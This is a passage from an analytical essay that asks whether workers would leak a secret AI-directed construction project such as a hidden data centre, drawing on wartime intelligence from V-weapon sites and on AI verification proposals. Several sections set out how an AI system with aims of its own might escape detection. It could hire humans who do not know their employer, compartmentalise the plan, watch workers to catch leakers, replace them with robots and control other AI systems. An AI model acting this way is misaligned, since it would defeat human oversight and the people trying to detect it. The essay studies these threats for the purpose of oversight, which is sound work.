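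The first reason to expect a leak is that many people would know something about the project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks that states could use to verify that others were keeping agreed rules on AI. Three of these depend on people rather than equipment: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence services. All three rely on large groups finding it hard to keep a secret.

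Most of this research concerns data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI systems. Baker and colleagues list the people who would know about a hidden one, including builders, maintenance and security staff, chip and electricity suppliers, and employees in finance, procurement and legal departments. An earlier proposal, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), adds local residents.

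The builders would probably outnumber the researchers. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three well-known AI models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. About 3,000 people were working on OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene in Texas in July 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide by the research institute Epoch AI. At the illustrative rates in the wartime leak model, a report would have a 45 per cent chance of getting out with 3,000 people and a 6 per cent chance with 287, although nobody knows the real rates.

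If AI systems take over the research, construction workers will matter even more as possible sources of intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that people may still build and maintain data centres when AI engineers have replaced human ones. Epoch AI adds that workers on a large site come from several organisations, which makes it hard to vet them all.

A site of this size is also visible from space. The computers give off so much heat that the cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, and satellite pictures of Abilene show rows of it beside the buildings. Epoch AI concludes that such a project would be much harder to hide than the Manhattan Project was. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its staff find data centres through news reports and satellite images, then study them using building permits and company disclosures. An investigator who received a worker's report could therefore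 check it against pictures, as the interpreters at Medmenham did.

This kind of tracking misses a great deal, even though the owners of most data centres are not trying to hide them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced a database that began with 13 large American sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that these held an estimated 15 per cent of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide by November 2025. It adds that state and local laws differ, so some building records are not public. In September 2026 a writer for the newsletter Slow Boring tried and failed to find out whether American companies were planning far more data centres than before.

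A more serious objection is that the builders might describe a site perfectly and still give nobody a reason to stop it, because a data centre, warehouse or factory has many lawful uses. Epoch AI admits that outsiders often don't know who is using the computers in a finished data centre. An electrician could report how much power the building will draw, but the wiring is the same whatever the computers are for. Watten's purpose was similarly hard to tell from its construction, whereas the ramps at the ski sites pointed at their target.

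Baker and colleagues have a partial answer to this. A worker who has never noticed anything wrong may still know a fact that contradicts what the owner has told the inspectors, such as the size of a room or the number of machines in it. The inspectors could ask workers to compare such facts with the owner's declaration. The workers would not have to understand the project, just as a labourer in 1943 did not have to understand the V-1. But this works only if the owner has declared the site, which the owner of a secret site would not have done.

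### Workers who don't know their employer

AI systems can already hire people. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) advertise jobs that need a human body. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reported more than 11,000 advertisements, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. An agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low. Semafor notes that safety campaigners have long warned about AI systems without bodies paying people to act for them.

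So far the customers appear to be mostly human. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, cites Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT who analysed 779 listings. Of these, 676 (87 per cent) were labelled as coming from people, 72 from AI agents and 31 from others. But YeckehZaare warned that he could not verify the labels from the public data, so a worker could not be sure whether a customer was human either.

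One listing offered €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of Porto City Hall for ten minutes and filming it. The listing gave no reason, but somebody did the job. This is evidence that people will do a harmless task without knowing its purpose, but it is weak evidence of how they would behave during months of work on a strange building. The site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé that most jobs were still basic.

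By December 2026 the company claimed more than 787,000 profiles of people for hire, though a profile does not show that the person has done any work. It has a staff of three. On the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, the company mentions experiments such as a laundromat managed by AI. Running a laundromat takes more coordination than delivering beer, but far less than putting up a large building.

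A larger project would need ordinary building firms, whose foremen could ask questions but might not ask many. The power-station story at Watten convinced local people even though they had good reason to distrust the Germans. A plausible explanation is easier to believe when people have no reason to distrust the client, and builders today often know little about the company that will use a building.

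### Who would hold the plan?

An AI system could also compartmentalise the work, so that each person knows only what his own task requires. This would be hard to do fully on a building site, because the electrician has to know where the pipes run, and people who eat lunch together can compare what they have been doing.

But an AI system might do without the managers who used to see the whole plan. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note for the organisation Forethought, describes a stage in which AI systems direct human manual workers. A system could coordinate many people on a complicated project by tracking what each person did and changing the plan as they worked. If software kept the plan and gave each worker only the next instruction, a draughtsman like Comps would have much less to copy.

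This would make a leak of drawings less likely but not impossible. A large building needs an electricity supply, specialised equipment and usually official permission, so people outside the site would have to see parts of the design. Intelligence services could also try to obtain the plan from the computers that held it, which Baker and colleagues list among the methods open to states. They consider it uncertain whether rewards and protection for whistleblowers would work against an organisation that tried hard to compartmentalise information and chose loyal staff.

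### Surveillance and pay

Davidson and Hadshar imagine workers wearing sensors, such as phones with cameras and microphones, so that an AI system can advise each of them in real time. They are interested in productivity, but the same recordings could show who had photographed a drawing or asked an unusual question. Software could watch thousands of people at once, and it would never fall asleep as the guards in Henri Brunet's copying shop did.

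An AI system would still have trouble watching its workers after work, when French building workers had their chance to talk. An employer who tried to record people's evenings would probably make them suspicious, and in many countries would be breaking the law. At the Mittelwerk, the Germans solved this problem only by keeping the prisoners in a guarded camp. An AI system that depended on ordinary employees could not do that, though one backed by a police state might.

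Baker and colleagues note that the usual ways of protecting internet messages were not designed for people who are on camera or whose computers have been tampered with. They suggest that inspectors have a secure building nearby, to which the organisation under inspection would regularly send employees. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that nobody could tell who had reported something. This might work between states that had signed an agreement, but an organisation hiding the whole project would not send its staff.

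*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes guaranteeing whistleblowers asylum and giving them channels that work even under intense state surveillance. It rates such programmes as highly feasible in less than a year. Setting up a programme may be that feasible, but workers also have to hear about it and trust it. Resistance networks gained that trust slowly, by recruiting friends of friends.

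Pay might keep some workers quiet, as OT wages probably did on the Atlantic Wall. Workers with no quarrel with their employer would have even less reason to risk a good job. But an employer who offered extra money for silence would reveal that there was something to hide.

The authorities can also pay whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues cite the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, which awarded whistleblowers $600 million in 2023. Each reward is 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that the report leads to. Rewards also encourage false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when somebody can confirm the report independently. The wartime networks rarely had money to offer on this scale, and a worker who was caught risked being shot.

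Fear of the project itself could be a stronger motive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, argues that people involved in forbidden AI research might report it because they are worried about the danger. Such a person would resemble the French worker who wanted Germany to lose. The argument applies to researchers who understand what they are working on, but hardly to an electrician who thinks he is wiring an ordinary data centre.

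### Robots instead of people

A leak becomes much less likely if robots can do the work. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that even dictators need soldiers, officials and a workforce, which spreads power through society. AI systems loyal to one person could replace all of them. A small group could then develop new weapons without human workers who might alert anyone.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower process in which nobody has to plan a seizure of power. Institutions serve human interests partly because people help run them, and people's influence could weaken as AI replaces their labour. The chance that a building worker will talk to an outsider is a small part of that influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress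 in robotics stalled, building projects would still need people.

Davidson and Hadshar expect a period in which AI systems can plan physical work but people still have to do it, because directing people requires only better software, and making millions of humanoid robots would take years even after engineers had developed a perfect one. The number of robots in the world last doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that robots making other robots could double their number in about a year at first. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) similarly concludes from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

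In that intermediate period, building sites might have more workers than they do today. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold, with a factor of two coming from office workers moving into manual jobs. An AI-directed project would then have an unusually large number of possible informants, and those who had recently been engineers or accountants would understand more of what they saw. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that the factor of ten is a guess, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

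Robots have become common on building sites but have not replaced the builders. In a survey reported by the trade magazine Contractor, 79 per cent of contractors used them in some capacity in 2026, up from 29 per cent a year earlier. The survey counted firms rather than hours of work, so a contractor with one machine on one site counted the same as one with many. Thibault (2026) writes in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* that small machines for repetitive tasks have had the most success, although this is beginning to change.

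The London start-up All3 plans to use four-legged robots to assemble a block of small flats in Koblenz, Germany, from early 2027. *AI is moving onto the construction site* (The Infinite Loop by Nebius), which relies largely on All3's own claims, reports that people will still have to do some of the work. All3 also has to design each building around what its robots can do.

Replacing most of the workers would not necessarily remove the best informed ones. Using camp prisoners to build the V-2 did not stop the informant in the German army's weapons office. The few technicians who repaired the robots on an AI-directed project might likewise see more of it than a thousand labourers. But if an AI system did the planning itself, the project would not need a weapons office, and there might be no one comparable to that informant.

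Baker and colleagues raise the possibility that AI systems could become informants. Developers could train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. People might remove this training, but they could then give the secret away. The idea is more promising against a human conspiracy than against an AI system with aims of its own, because such a system might control the other AI systems on the project.

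### Somebody to tell

A worker in a functioning democracy today can report a suspicious site much more easily than a Frenchman could in 1943. Hollard had to carry his reports over the Swiss border, whereas a worker today can ring the police, a regulator or a newspaper the same evening. The authorities could also act on weaker evidence than the Allies needed. Inspecting a building site is cheap and, unlike bombing it, doesn't kill anyone, so a single odd report might be enough to justify a visit.

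Somebody would still have to take the report seriously, and MI5 failed to do that with Jacques de Duve. A worker who claimed that an AI system was running his building site for a sinister purpose might not be taken much more seriously. As more people take their instructions from software, an AI system running a building site will also become too ordinary to attract attention.

The report also has to come early enough. Epoch AI says a site like Abilene takes about two years to build, but notes that xAI reportedly built its Colossus 1 data centre in 122 days, close to the time the British thought a ski site took. Hollard produced his first list of ski sites in less time than that, so four months is long enough for a leak if somebody is already looking. The modified sites, which the Germans could build in eight days, left far less time.

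All this assumes that the authorities are independent of the project. If a government ran the project, or depended on the AI system running it, a worker would need a foreign power to report to, as the French had in London. The draft treaty on superintelligence relies mainly on its member states to supply intelligence, including intelligence on countries that have not signed. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services, as Baker and colleagues point out. But if every government depended on the same AI system, workers would have no outside power to report to.

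### Which wartime conditions would have to return

The wartime leaks depended on many people working on the sites and some of them going home at night. An AI-directed building project today would also need many workers, and some would go home at night unless the project could lock them up. This would probably remain true until robots could do most of the building and repairs.

The workers in France also had a reason to talk, because their country was occupied and the German uniforms showed them whom they were working for. This condition is the most doubtful one on an AI-directed project, where workers might not know who had hired them or have anything against their employer. Even in France, only a small share of the workers seem to have reported anything. If workers had no such motive, a report might come only from a far larger workforce, or from a worker who came across something plainly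 dangerous.

Finally, the British wanted the information. They told the networks what to look for, compared their reports with photographs and had the means to attack the sites. Police forces, regulators, journalists and satellite analysts could do much of this today, but they would have to know that AI-directed projects were worth looking for. A worker on such a project would need to suspect something and have a contact to report it to, as Daudemard did in Rouen.
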